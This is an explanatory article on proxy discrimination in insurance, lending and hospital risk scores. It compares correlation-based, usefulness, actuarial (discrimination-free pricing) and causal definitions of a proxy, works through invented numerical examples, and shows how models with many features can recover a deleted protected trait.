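# Proxy discrimination in AI risk scores for professionals and patients

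## How risk scores are built and used

Proxy discrimination means treating people differently based on data that stand in for a characteristic the law forbids a decision-maker to use, such as race, sex or disability. The problem arises where organisations use risk scores to make decisions. A risk score is a number that a statistical model gives a person to predict a future loss, such as a loan default, an insurance claim, a complaint or a hospital stay. The model's inputs, such as a postcode, a past claim or a doctor's prescribing rate, are called features. The target is the recorded outcome that developers train the model to predict, and it may differ from what the users of the score care about. Insurers have used formulas to set people's premiums for decades, at first with a handful of features and now sometimes with hundreds.

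### From application to decision

A driver who applies for car insurance supplies some features directly, such as age, address and type of car. The insurer adds others from driving records and from companies that sell data. It has already trained its model on earlier customers, whose features and later claims it knows. Training means searching for the weights that bring the model's predictions closest to those claims. The insurer then applies the same weights to the new driver's features to predict that driver's claims.

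The standard tool is the generalised linear model, a form of regression that insurers usually set up so that each feature multiplies the price. If Y is the cost of a year's claims, x₁ to xₖ are the features and the b's are the weights, then

log E[Y] = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

Taking the exponential of both sides turns the sum into the product of a base premium and one factor per feature. Kelvin and colleagues give a hypothetical table of such factors for car insurance, with a base premium of $850. Drivers under 25 pay 1.25 times that, drivers aged 31 to 35 pay 1.125 times, and women pay 0.975 times what men pay. A 22-year-old man therefore pays $1,062.50 and a 33-year-old woman pays about $932. People who share all their rating factors form one risk class and pay the same premium, as Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Risk Classification* explains.

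To stop pricing by sex, an insurer would delete one line of this table and refit the rest. Only age would remain, so anyone could see what the price depends on. This is much harder to see in a machine-learning model that combines several hundred features in ways no table can display.

The outcome a model is built to predict can also affect how fairly it treats different groups. *A Practical Guide to Navigating Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Leong, Moncher and Jordan, 2024) describes research on the models that the US Internal Revenue Service built to choose whom to audit. The burden of audits was less unequal between groups when the models predicted how much money a taxpayer had failed to report instead of whether the taxpayer had complied at all.

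Insurers then use the prediction in two decisions. In underwriting, they decide whether to accept the applicant and on what terms, and in rating, they decide what to charge. State regulators in the United States coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), and the NAIC's July draft, *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026), defines the models for each decision separately. A lender similarly decides whether to approve a loan and what interest rate to set. A hospital may instead use the score to rank patients, so that staff call the people at the top of the list first.

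In practice, underwriting and rating overlap. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Potential Bias in Marketing and Underwriting Practices in Property and Casualty Insurance* (2026) gives sample underwriting guidelines for a fictitious car insurer. The company accepts drivers aged 16 to 75, rejects anyone with a drink-driving or reckless-driving violation in the past five years, and reserves its preferred rates for drivers with no at-fault accident in the past three. The last rule affects the price even though it is an underwriting guideline. An insurer may check an application against such guidelines before rating it, or a rule in the rating step may send the application to a human underwriter. Some insurers have several tiers with different rates, so the choice of tier partly determines the price. For commercial customers, whose risks can be unusual, an underwriter may also raise or lower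 the model's price based on a judgement about staff training or the condition of the premises.

The overlap between underwriting and pricing weakens any rule that covers only one of them. The American Academy of Actuaries warns that when the law bans a rating variable, companies may change their marketing or underwriting to avoid customers they now expect to price inaccurately, which could undermine the purpose of the ban. Underwriting also determines whose losses enter the next set of training data. An insurer that refuses to cover houses above a certain age collects no claims data on them, and if those houses are mostly in minority neighbourhoods, its loss data becomes skewed.

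### Why insurers classify risk

An insurer that charges everyone the same price risks losing the customers who are cheapest to insure. Suppose half its customers cost it $400 a year each, the other half cost $1,200 each, and it charges them all $800. Customers who know they are cheap to insure have a reason to switch to a competitor or go without cover. If they all leave, the insurer collects $800 from each remaining customer, who costs it $1,200, and it must raise the price or fail. This is called adverse selection. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)* (2005), the professional standard for US actuaries (the specialists who estimate insurance costs), defines it as one party acting on what it knows or suspects about risk, to the financial disadvantage of the insurance system. The standard gives the historical example of nineteenth-century assessment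 societies, which failed after selling life insurance at rates that did not depend on age.

The American Academy of Actuaries lists solvency, fairness between policyholders and the availability of cover among its reasons for classifying risk. The solvency argument is strongest where people buy cover voluntarily and can judge their own risk. It is weaker where the law requires everyone to buy cover and bars all insurers from using the same feature, because low-risk customers cannot leave for a better deal. Even so, the Actuarial Standards Board points out that a legal ban on screening for a characteristic may lead people who have it to apply in greater numbers or for larger amounts, raising costs for everyone.

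The argument about fairness between policyholders relies on a standard usually called actuarial fairness, under which each person's price should match that person's expected cost. Differences in rates are equitable if they reflect material differences in expected cost. Leong and colleagues quote a similar principle from the Casualty Actuarial Society, under which a rate is not unfairly discriminatory if it is a sound estimate of the expected value of all future costs of the individual risk. On this view, it is fair to charge a costly group more and unfair to make lower-cost customers subsidize it.

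Actuarial fairness does not require proof of cause. Under the 2005 standard, actuaries must choose characteristics related to the expected outcome, but they can show the relationship by correlation alone, without explaining why it holds. This makes actuarial fairness workable, because insurers can rarely prove causes. It also leaves room for proxies, because a feature can pass even if it correlates with losses partly or wholly through its link to race or sex. In a draft revision open for comment until May 2024, the Actuarial Standards Board proposed that actuaries should have a rational explanation showing that the relationship is not "obscure, irrelevant, or arbitrary". The draft still does not require proof of cause, but it adds sections on unintended bias and legally protected classes. The Board's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists the revision as still in development.

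The law does not always treat a price that matches expected cost as fair. Several US states and the European Union forbid car insurers to set rates by gender, and Leong and colleagues note that these bans apply even if the data show real differences in losses. An actuary may see this as unfair, since some drivers then pay more than their expected cost and others pay less. Leong and colleagues respond that society decides what counts as fair and that mathematics alone cannot settle the question.

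### Outside data and outside models

Insurers now get much of their information about applicants from outside the application form and their own claims files. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025), in force since October 2025, calls this material "external consumer data and information sources". The term covers sources that an insurer uses to supplement or replace traditional underwriting factors, or to establish "lifestyle indicators". It includes credit scores, social media habits, purchasing habits, home ownership, education, professional licences and court records. The definition varies by product. For life insurers, it includes an occupation with no direct relationship to mortality, illness or longevity. For car insurers, it includes telematics, which is driving data transmitted by a device in the car. For health insurers, it excludes medical records.

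The definition extends to any risk score that an insurer or an outside company derives from such data. One model's output can thus become another model's input, and an insurer may buy a single number without seeing the dozens of items behind it. Those items include several commonly suspected proxies. In *From Health Inequities to Societal Bias*, Poon Affat (2025) reports an expert panel's view that postcodes often correlate strongly with race, income and historical redlining (lenders' refusal to serve minority neighbourhoods), and that education and credit scores are also common proxies.

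Insurers often buy the model along with the data. *Life Insurance AI/ML Survey Results* (Gaffney, 2023) presents the answers 161 US life insurers gave to state regulators. Outside companies had developed 54% of the AI and machine-learning models these insurers used for pricing and underwriting, and nearly half of the pricing and underwriting models made decisions automatically instead of assisting a person. LexisNexis, Milliman and TransUnion were among the most used vendors. In the same series of surveys, 88% of car insurers, 70% of home insurers and 58% of life insurers used AI or machine-learning models, planned to, or were exploring them. Unlike the other two surveys, the life survey counted generalised linear models, so the gap between life insurers and the others was wider than these figures suggest. In a later survey announced by the NAIC, 84% of health insurers were already using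 AI or machine learning in some capacity.

The Colorado Division of Insurance holds the insurer responsible for meeting its requirements even when a vendor supplies the data or the algorithm, and the NAIC draft does the same for property and casualty insurance. Getting information about a vendor's product can still be difficult for regulators. In one case described in NAIC materials (2025), regulators drafted a bulletin telling insurers to stop using an outside company, but they received the missing information soon afterwards and no longer needed the bulletin. Under the 2026 draft, vendors would join a shared registry voluntarily and commit to answering regulators' questions within set times, and a regulator could bar insurers from using a model whose vendor refused.

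### Borrowers, policyholders, patients and professionals

Borrowers get scores that predict whether they will repay. Lenders use these scores to approve or refuse applications and to set loan terms. The same credit history can also affect people in other markets, since life insurers in Gaffney's survey made heavy use of credit-based insurance scores.

Risk scores for policyholders usually predict the cost of future claims. Actuaries often fit one model to how often claims occur and another to how much each claim costs, then multiply the two predictions.

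Most US hospitals now run predictive models inside their electronic records to flag patients who may deteriorate on the ward or need follow-up after they leave. A high score can help these patients because it brings them attention, and the harm falls on sick people whose scores are too low. Poon Affat describes a widely discussed case of this harm, in which a score used past spending as a stand-in for medical need.

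The insurance risk of professionals, especially doctors who buy malpractice cover, depends partly on other people. A doctor's record of complaints and claims reflects both the doctor's conduct and the patient panel, the set of patients the doctor treats. A model can therefore use this record as a proxy for a protected characteristic of either the doctor or the patients.

### The trait that is missing from the data

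A protected trait is a characteristic that the law forbids a decision-maker to use. The list depends on the law and the product. For credit, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) lists race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith exercise of consumer-credit rights. Colorado's insurance statute adds disability, sexual orientation and gender identity, among others. Age is on the credit list, but The Actuary's *The Old and the Beautiful* explains that US health law requires insurers to vary the price of individual major medical policies by age, within a limit.

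US law distinguishes two forms of discrimination, which the U.S. Supreme Court contrasted in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, and the plaintiff must establish a discriminatory intent or motive. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice burdens a protected group more heavily than others and lacks a legitimate justification.

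Suppose a lender refuses every application from a postcode where most residents are Black. If its managers chose the postcode because of the residents' race, the refusal is disparate treatment, even though no form asked about race. If they chose it because earlier loans there had often gone unpaid, the intent is missing but the burden on Black applicants is the same, and the refusal is disparate impact unless the lender can justify it. Whether applicants can bring a disparate-impact claim depends on which law applies. The Supreme Court accepted such claims under the Fair Housing Act, but the CFPB concluded in an April 2026 rule that the credit statute does not allow them. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), neutral criteria violate the credit statute under that rule only if they function as proxies and the lender applies them with discriminatory intent.

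Even when developers take the obvious precaution of deleting race from the data, a model's outcomes may still differ by race. When the insurance department of Washington, D.C. examined car insurance prices, it found that Black drivers, and to a lesser degree Hispanic drivers, paid higher premiums than white and Asian drivers, and that the racial differences in losses were larger still. Leong and colleagues quote the department's conclusion that a difference in premiums is not enough to establish bias. That conclusion is sound, but a difference in premiums doesn't rule out bias either. A model that prices driving risk accurately would produce a gap if losses differed by race, and so would a model that had reconstructed race from postcodes and credit records and charged for it. The two models could produce the same average gap but charge quite different prices to a careful Black driver with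 a clean record.

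## What makes a feature a proxy

Telling an accurate model from one that has reconstructed race requires a definition of a proxy, but existing definitions conflict. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) surveys earlier work and finds definitions based on statistical association, causation or intention. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* finds similar variety among courts, scholars, state bodies and companies. It argues that developers who decide what makes a variable racial have taken over a role that once belonged to judges.

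An invented example shows where the definitions differ. An insurer has equal numbers of customers in districts A and B. In A, 20% of customers have a protected trait, and in B 80% do. The expected yearly cost is 100 for a customer without the trait and 200 for a customer with it, plus 50 for anyone who lives in B. The insurer is not allowed to use the trait, so it charges each customer the average cost for their district.

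| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of customers with the trait | 20% | 80% |
| Expected cost without the trait | 100 | 150 |
| Expected cost with the trait | 200 | 250 |
| Average cost, and so the price | 120 | 230 |

Customers in B pay 110 more than customers in A, although living in B adds only 50 to anyone's cost.

### Correlation with the trait

Under the simplest definition, a feature is a proxy if it correlates strongly with a protected trait. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) describes proxies this way in its survey of insurance regulation. In the example, living in B has a correlation of 0.6 with the trait, so the district is a proxy. An auditor can check this without seeing the model or any claims.

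This definition's weakness also comes from leaving out the claims. Suppose the trait did not affect cost, and B cost 50 more only because its roads were busier. The insurer would charge 100 in A and 150 in B, and knowing who had the trait would not improve its predictions. The correlation would still be 0.6, so the district would still count as a proxy.

The definition can also miss a feature that matters. If 45% of customers in A and 55% in B had the trait, the correlation would be only 0.1, which few people would call strong. But if the trait added 1,000 to a customer's cost instead of 100, it would add 100 to the price gap between the districts, more than the 60 it adds in the original example, where the correlation is much stronger.

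Tschantz illustrates the problem with two sentences about lending. The first, that postcode is a proxy for race, means that the two are associated. The second, that a credit-scoring model uses postcode as a proxy for race, describes what the model does with that association. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) draws a similar distinction in EU law, proposing one test for proxy capacity and another for proxy use. It treats a case as direct discrimination only if the claimant can establish both.

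### Why the feature is useful

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, treat proxy discrimination as a subset of disparate impact in which a practice is useful to a firm at least partly because it burdens the protected group more.

In their main example, a life insurer's model sets higher premiums for members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to genetic tests for BRCA variants, which strongly predict certain cancers. Membership helps the model predict claims because it is a proxy for genetic risk, since members are relatively likely to have a family connection to those cancers. The surcharge also falls disproportionately on Black applicants, but Prince and Schwarcz conclude that membership is probably not a proxy for race. If the insurer added race to the model, membership would still predict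 claims just as well, whereas if it added genetic risk, membership would probably stop predicting them.

An analyst who has data on the trait can run this comparison on any feature. In the two districts, living in B has a weight of 110 in the model without the trait and 50 in the model with it, so part of the district's usefulness came from the trait. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, treat this kind of shift in weight as the statistical sign of proxy discrimination.

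Prince and Schwarcz also explain that proxy discrimination will persist when the trait itself causes the loss, as with the gene for Huntington's disease. A model without genetic data will put weight on family history or on visits to a support group's website, and no amount of other data will replace the gene as a predictor. They call this causal proxy discrimination.

In opaque proxy discrimination, a trait predicts an outcome because it stands in for something that firms cannot yet measure well. Sex predicts car insurance claims partly because young women tend to drive more safely than young men, and how carefully someone drives is hard to measure. If the law bans sex as a feature, a model will rely on other features that stand in for sex until better data on driving, such as the frequency of sudden stops, make them unnecessary.

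The third type is indirect proxy discrimination, in which better data exist but the firm has not put them into the model. Suppose a job requires tall workers and an employer has no record of applicants' heights. A hiring model might use viewing habits to infer sex, because sex is correlated with height. The employer can end this by recording applicants' heights.

The usefulness test explains why the district can be a proxy in one version of the example and not in another, which the correlation definition cannot explain. However, the test only classifies features as proxies or not, and the words "at least in part" set no minimum. A feature would qualify whether 1% or all of its predictive power came from race.

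### The actuarial definition

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) show how to calculate the amount in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*. Miao and Pesenti (2026) credit them with the first mathematical definitions of direct and indirect discrimination in insurance in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*.

Let Y be a customer's cost, x the permitted features and d the value of the protected trait. E[Y | x, d] is the expected cost of a person with those features and that trait value. P(d | x) is the share of people with features x who have trait value d. The unaware price, which is the best prediction from the permitted features alone, is then

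unaware price(x) = Σ_d E[Y | x, d] · P(d | x)

For district A this gives 100 × 0.8 + 200 × 0.2 = 120, and for B it gives 150 × 0.2 + 250 × 0.8 = 230.

The insurer can arrive at the same two prices without calculating this sum or knowing anyone's trait, by averaging the claims in each district. The formula shows that this average still includes an inference about the trait. The first term, E[Y | x, d], is a person's expected cost once the trait is known, so it requires no such inference. The second term, P(d | x), infers the trait from the features. It gives everyone in A a 20% chance of having the trait and everyone in B an 80% chance, and the unaware price is based on those chances.

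The discrimination-free price replaces P(d | x) with one fixed set of weights P(d) for every customer:

discrimination-free price(x) = Σ_d E[Y | x, d] · P(d)

A natural choice for P(d) is the trait's share among all the insurer's customers, which is 50% here, although Lindholm and colleagues allow other fixed weights. The price in A becomes 100 × 0.5 + 200 × 0.5 = 150, and the price in B becomes 150 × 0.5 + 250 × 0.5 = 200. The gap shrinks from 110 to 50, which is the district's own effect, because the adjustment removes the 60 that came from the district acting as a proxy for the trait.

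If living in B adds nothing to cost, the unaware prices are 120 in A and 180 in B, and the discrimination-free price is 150 in both. The whole remaining gap of 60 is due to proxy discrimination. The insurer would correctly find that the district predicts claims well, but the district would do so only by indicating who is likely to have the trait.

*A Scalable Toolbox for Exposing Indirect Discrimination in Insurance Rates* (Côté, Côté and Charpentier, 2026) calls the discrimination-free price the aware premium and defines a customer's proxy vulnerability as the unaware premium minus the aware premium. In the original example, proxy vulnerability is plus 30 for everyone in B and minus 30 for everyone in A. A customer in B without the trait therefore pays 30 extra because of the neighbours, and a customer in A with the trait gets a discount of 30 for the same reason.

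When the trait has two values, 0 and 1, subtracting one formula from the other gives

unaware − discrimination-free = (E[Y | x, 1] − E[Y | x, 0]) × (P(1 | x) − P(1))

For B this is 100 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 30. The product is zero if either bracket is zero, so an unaware price discriminates by proxy only if the features carry information about the trait and the trait still makes a difference to expected cost among people with the same features. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024) derive both conditions in *What is fair?*. In their car insurance example, if data on how people drive explained their claims so well that knowing a driver's sex added nothing, the data would not be a proxy for sex, even if men and women drove very differently.

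The same paper extends the definition to any pricing rule. A second insurer might have the same costs, the same number of customers in each district and the same overall share of customers with the trait, and differ only in that its customers with the trait live in equal numbers in A and B. A rule avoids proxy discrimination if it always produces the same prices for two such insurers. The unaware rule produces 120 and 230 for the first insurer but 150 and 200 for the second. The discrimination-free rule produces 150 and 200 for both. An insurer that raised its prices wherever the trait was common would also discriminate by proxy, even if the trait had no effect on cost, because its prices would change with the mix of residents.

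This definition depends on the recorded costs and on the list of protected traits. If claims records overstated losses in B, the error would count as the district's own effect. So would the 50 if it came from a second protected trait on which the insurer had no data. Lindholm and colleagues state that their adjustment does not try to correct past or present injustice, so if public neglect had made B's roads dangerous, its residents would still pay for that. The price also has practical limits as a remedy, starting with the fact that the insurer must collect data on the trait.

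In a newer actuarial alternative, Miao and Pesenti treat a price as free of discrimination if small changes in the distribution of the protected trait would not change it. They look for the smallest adjustment to the insurer's probabilities that makes the price meet this condition.

### Causal definitions

The formulas above treat all associations alike, whatever produced them. Causal definitions begin with a diagram of what influences what. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), Kilbertus and colleagues consider features that the protected trait influences and that an analyst has labelled as proxies. A prediction R is free of proxy discrimination through such a feature F if

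P(R | do(F = f)) = P(R | do(F = f′)) for all values f and f′

The expression do(F = f) means that someone sets the feature to f, as in an experiment, instead of observing who already has that value. The condition therefore requires that changing the feature alone would not change the prediction.

This is stricter than the actuarial definition. Moving a customer from A to B raises the unaware price by 110 and the discrimination-free price by 50. If the analyst has labelled the district as a proxy, both prices fail. But Kilbertus and colleagues also let the analyst classify a feature as one that the trait influences in an acceptable way. If the analyst puts the district in that class, even the full gap of 110 is acceptable. The result therefore depends largely on how the analyst labels the feature, which the mathematics does not determine.

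Whether the district is a proxy also depends on why it is associated with the trait. Suppose the trait does not influence where people live, and the insurer has more customers with the trait in B only because of where it advertised. Then there is no causal path from the trait to the district, so the district is not a proxy in this causal sense, even though customers in B still pay 30 more than the discrimination-free price.

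Lindholm and colleagues give three reasons for avoiding causal assumptions in insurance. First, inferring a trait requires only an association. Second, many associations in an insurer's data come from its particular mix of customers. Third, insurers often do not understand the existing causal relations well, especially with many features. Some causes of claims, such as a driver's current state of health, never appear in the data. Under additional causal assumptions, however, the discrimination-free price equals the causal effect of the permitted features on cost.

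### Definitions that require intent

Under the narrowest definition, a feature is a proxy only if the firm uses it in order to discriminate. InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators debate need for proxy discrimination protections in insurance* reports a 2024 debate in which Robert Gordon of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association defended this view. He gave the example of an insurer that charges young drivers more, a practice that in California disproportionately affects Hispanic drivers. He said the insurer commits unlawful proxy discrimination if it uses age to discriminate against Hispanic drivers, but that if it uses age because age predicts driving behaviour, the effect on them is a disparate impact that the law does not prohibit.

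The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about employment in *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins*, which Prince and Schwarcz cite. An employer had fired a worker whose pension was close to vesting. The Court treated years of service as distinct from age, although the two correlate. It added that the case would be different if an employer targeted workers by pension status because it assumed they were older. The 2026 US credit rule likewise requires discriminatory intent.

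A definition based on intent fits redlining, where firms refused to serve Black neighbourhoods and gave other reasons. Prince and Schwarcz cite research finding that the refusals did not reflect the risk in those neighbourhoods, so location was useful to the firms only as a way to exclude people. The definition also does not cover a firm that did not know its model relied on race.

That second property is a serious drawback for machine-learning models. If one insurer's managers charged 120 in A and 230 in B because they disliked people with the trait, and another insurer got the same prices from a regression, only the first would count as using a proxy. Peter Kochenburger, a consumer representative in the 2024 debate, argued that AI and predictive models make unintentional proxy discrimination much more likely, if not inevitable. Côté and colleagues leave intent out of their definition of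 fairness and consider only the prices.

### Postcode, credit history, night driving and opioid prescribing

Gordon defended higher car insurance prices in cities with the phrase "place, not race". He said that urban losses are higher too, so urban drivers pay in proportion to their risk. But prices can match average losses even when a postcode is partly a proxy. Customers in district B cost 230 on average and pay 230, yet more than half of the gap between the two districts is a proxy effect. To test for this, an analyst has to compare people of the same race in different postcodes. Under the actuarial definition, the postcode is purely a proxy for race if their losses are the same, and not a proxy at all if their losses differ as much as the prices do.

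Credit history raises the same question, but there is less agreement about why it predicts insurance claims. Prince and Schwarcz describe two explanations. People with low incomes may be more likely to claim for losses only slightly above their deductible, the part of a loss that the customer pays. Credit history would then be partly a proxy for income, and critics suspect it is also a proxy for race. Alternatively, people who manage credit carefully may also take more care to avoid losses. Prince and Schwarcz thought much of the evidence available in 2020 supported this second explanation. Credit history correlates with race in either case, so it is a proxy under the correlation definition. It is not a proxy under a definition that requires intent, because insurers almost certainly don't use it to discriminate.

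Whether credit history is a proxy or a protected trait also depends on the jurisdiction. Côté and colleagues list credit score among the variables that insurers may not use in Ontario. There it is itself a protected trait, and other features can be proxies for it. Legislators sometimes protect a proxy outright. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* explains that the US law against genetic discrimination counts family medical history, as well as test results, as genetic information.

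Night driving is harder to classify. It plausibly causes losses itself, because visibility is worse and drivers are more likely to be tired, but it could also track race, for example in a city where most night-shift workers belong to one racial group. Under the correlation definition, a feature that both causes losses and tracks race is a proxy. Under the actuarial definition, it can be both a genuine risk factor and a proxy, and the insurer has to find out how much of its weight comes from each role.

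Lindholm and colleagues show this division with invented health insurance figures in which sex is the protected trait and smoking is a permitted feature. Smokers make 0.229 claims a year and non-smokers 0.176. Women claim more often than men whether or not they smoke, and 85% of the smokers are women, compared with 30% of the non-smokers. Averaging the women's and men's rates with the same weights for smokers and non-smokers changes the two figures to 0.200 and 0.184. The difference falls from about 0.053 to 0.016, so roughly 70% of the apparent effect of smoking was due to sex. The insurer can keep smoking status in the model with the smaller weight. For night driving, the corresponding check compares night drivers with day drivers of the same race.

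Lindholm and colleagues contrast such mixed cases with a policyholder's native language. Where only members of one race speak a certain language, it can reveal race very accurately but has little direct effect on claims, so almost all of its weight would come from its link to race. Diabetes is a mixed case like smoking because it predicts health costs directly and is more common in some ethnic groups.

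A doctor's opioid prescribing rate can be a proxy for a trait of the doctor's patients. Suppose a malpractice insurer finds that doctors who prescribe more opioids face more claims. Some may prescribe carelessly, but others may treat many people with disabling chronic pain, so the rate also measures how many of their patients are disabled. To separate the two, the insurer would compare doctors with similar patient panels and keep only the weight that the prescribing rate still has in that comparison. The formulas work if d stands for the share of disabled patients in the panel. But a definition that covers only the customer's own traits would miss this problem, because the customer is the doctor and the trait belongs to the patients.

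### The objection that everything correlates

Almost every useful feature correlates with some protected trait. Income, occupation, address, type of car and medical history all differ between groups. If correlation makes a feature a proxy, an insurer that must avoid proxies can hardly classify risk.

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, construct a model with two permitted features that correlate with the protected trait, one at 0.1 and the other at 0.9. Expected cost depends only on the feature with the weaker correlation, so the trait adds nothing to the prediction once that feature is known. If the law required prices to be statistically independent of the trait, an insurer could not base its price on this feature alone. A competitor could do so if the feature and the trait happened to be uncorrelated among its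 customers, even though the feature would predict losses equally well for both companies.

The objection succeeds against the correlation definition but fails against the usefulness test and the actuarial definition, because both also require the trait to contribute to the prediction. In this model the trait contributes nothing, so the unaware price is free of proxy discrimination despite the correlations. Where a feature does carry some information about the trait, the discrimination-free price keeps the feature and changes only its weight. Banning the district in the first example, by contrast, would have removed the 50 due to B along with the 60 due to the trait.

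A weaker form of the objection still holds, because in real data the trait's contribution will rarely be exactly zero, so most features will be proxies to some small degree. Prince and Schwarcz concede that identifying proxy discrimination is easy in theory and immensely difficult in practice. Life expectancy, for instance, differs by sex partly because of biology, partly because of habits an insurer could record, such as smoking, and partly because of social roles that nobody can readily measure. The practical question is then how much proxying to tolerate. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers could develop caps on proxy power over time, as courts and developers learn more about particular variables. Caps require a measure of proxying, and Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, derive one by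 splitting each feature's effect on the price into a direct part and a proxy part.

### Proxy discrimination and disparate impact

In the 2024 debate, Iowa's insurance commissioner, Doug Ommen, asked why regulators needed the idea of proxy discrimination if the real question was whether disparate impact was a problem. One answer is that proxy discrimination and disparate impact can each occur without the other.

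Disparate impact can occur without proxy discrimination. In the version where the trait makes no difference to cost and B costs 50 more because of its busy roads, the prices are 100 in A and 150 in B. People with the trait pay 140 on average, because 80% of them live in B, while people without it pay 110. The district is not a proxy for the trait, because knowing the trait would not change any prediction. But if the insurer could predict the same losses from mileage with a smaller price gap between the groups, its justification for using the district would fail, and the result would be disparate impact.

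Proxy discrimination can occur without disparate impact. Suppose the trait again adds 100 to cost, but living in A adds 60 and living in B adds nothing. In A, customers without the trait cost 160 and customers with it cost 260, and one fifth have the trait, so the average is 180. In B they cost 100 and 200, and four fifths have the trait, so the average is again 180. The insurer charges everyone 180, so neither group pays more than the other. The discrimination-free prices are 210 in A and 150 in B. Everyone in B pays 30 extra because so many of their neighbours have the trait, which is common enough there to cancel exactly the 60 that living in A adds.

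Under discrimination-free prices, people with the trait would pay 162 on average and people without it 198, so removing the proxy would create a difference where none existed. *What is fair?* gives a similar health insurance example in which, when age and sex correlate strongly, average prices for women and men differ more under the discrimination-free price than under the unaware price.

Prince and Schwarcz would not count the flat price of 180 as proxy discrimination, because they require a disparate impact and the price has none. The district is also useless to the insurer, since both districts cost the same on average. For Lindholm and colleagues, the flat price is a clear case, because the price in each district would change if people with the trait lived in equal numbers in both.

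## How models with hundreds of features recover a deleted trait

The easiest response to a ban on using a protected trait is to delete it from the data. Computer scientists call this fairness through unawareness, and it fails when the remaining features happen to encode the same information. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes Barocas and Selbst's term for this problem, "redundant encodings". A single feature can reveal the trait, as when a first name reveals sex. A combination of features can too, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of browsing history.

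### Where the trait's weight goes

If people with the trait cost more, a model trained without the trait predicts costs that are too low for them and too high for everyone else. Training reduces both errors by adding weight to any feature that is more common among people with the trait.

A linear regression shows exactly how much weight moves. Let x be a permitted feature, and let d be 1 for people with the trait and 0 for everyone else. Suppose expected cost is a + bx + cd, so that b is the feature's own effect and c is the trait's. Suppose also that among people with feature value x, the share with the trait is g + hx. An insurer that leaves out d then gets

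E[Y | x] = (a + cg) + (b + ch)x

The feature's weight changes from b to b + ch. Statisticians call the extra ch omitted-variable bias. In the earlier example of two districts, h was 0.6, so the weight on living in B was 50 + 100 × 0.6 = 110.

With many features, every weight can change in this way. Together, the changes add c(h₁x₁ + … + hₖxₖ) to the prediction. This is c times the best linear estimate of the trait from all the features, apart from a constant. The regression therefore contains an estimate of each customer's trait, although no single weight reveals it.

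Tree models can do the same through combinations of features. A tree divides customers by one feature, divides each part by another, and predicts the average cost in each final group. A random forest averages many such trees. In the invented example below, the four groups are the same size, the trait again adds 100 to cost, and living in the city adds 50.

| | Share with the trait | Average cost |
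|---|---|---|
| City, owns home | 80% | 230 |
| City, rents | 20% | 170 |
| Suburb, owns home | 20% | 120 |
| Suburb, rents | 80% | 180 |

Half of all owners and half of all renters have the trait, and so do half the people in each location, so neither feature alone correlates with the trait. A regression that adds up the effects of the two features puts a weight of 50 on the city and none on home ownership. Its prices are 200 in the city and 150 in the suburb, the same as the discrimination-free prices. A tree splits by location, then by ownership within each location, and predicts the four averages in the table. Its predictions are more accurate, but the gap of 60 between owners and renters in each location comes entirely from the trait.

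### How weak signals add up

A model can recover a deleted trait without any strong proxy if it has enough weak ones. Suppose each feature follows a bell curve with the same spread among people with and without the trait, but its average is 0.1 standard deviations higher among those with it. A randomly chosen person with the trait then has a higher value of a given feature than a randomly chosen person without it only about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Researchers call this percentage the area under the curve, or AUC.

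Now add up n independent features of this kind. The gap between the group averages grows to 0.1n, but the standard deviation of the sum grows only to √n, because much of the random variation cancels out. Measured in standard deviations, the gap is therefore 0.1√n. Comparing two random people involves the variation of both, which introduces a further √2:

AUC = Φ(0.1√n / √2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For 400 features the formula gives Φ(1.41), or about 92%. One malpractice insurer scores doctors on more than 1,500 attributes. If a model had 1,500 independent features of the same strength, the formula would give 99.7%.

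But real features overlap. Income, rent and the value of a car tend to rise together, so the second and third add less information than the first. If every pair of features has the same correlation ρ within each group, √n in the formula becomes √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)). The table shows how much difference this makes.

| Number of features | AUC if independent | AUC if ρ = 0.01 | AUC if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
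| 1 | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| 25 | 64% | 62% | 58% |
| 100 | 76% | 69% | 58% |
| 400 | 92% | 74% | 59% |

With a correlation of 0.1, the AUC never exceeds 59%, however many features the insurer adds. Recovering the trait therefore requires many features that differ from one another. Estimating hundreds of small weights also takes a lot of data, especially when claims are rare. In the car insurance data that Côté and colleagues studied, about 97% of the records had no claim.

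Correlation between features can also make the trait easier to recover. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.9, and only the first differs between the groups, by the usual 0.1 standard deviations. Subtracting most of the second from the first removes variation that they share and leaves the group difference intact. The gap rises to 0.23 standard deviations, even though the second feature alone is useless for predicting the trait.

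If the trait doesn't affect cost, a model's ability to infer it doesn't affect prices. In a linear regression, the inference adds c × R² to the average price gap between the groups, where c is the amount the trait adds to cost and R² is the share of the trait's variation that the features explain. If the groups are equal in size and c is $100, one of the weak features adds 25 cents to the gap, and all 400, if independent, add $50. The district in the earlier example, which had a correlation of 0.6 with the trait, would add only $36.

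### Why removing single features fails

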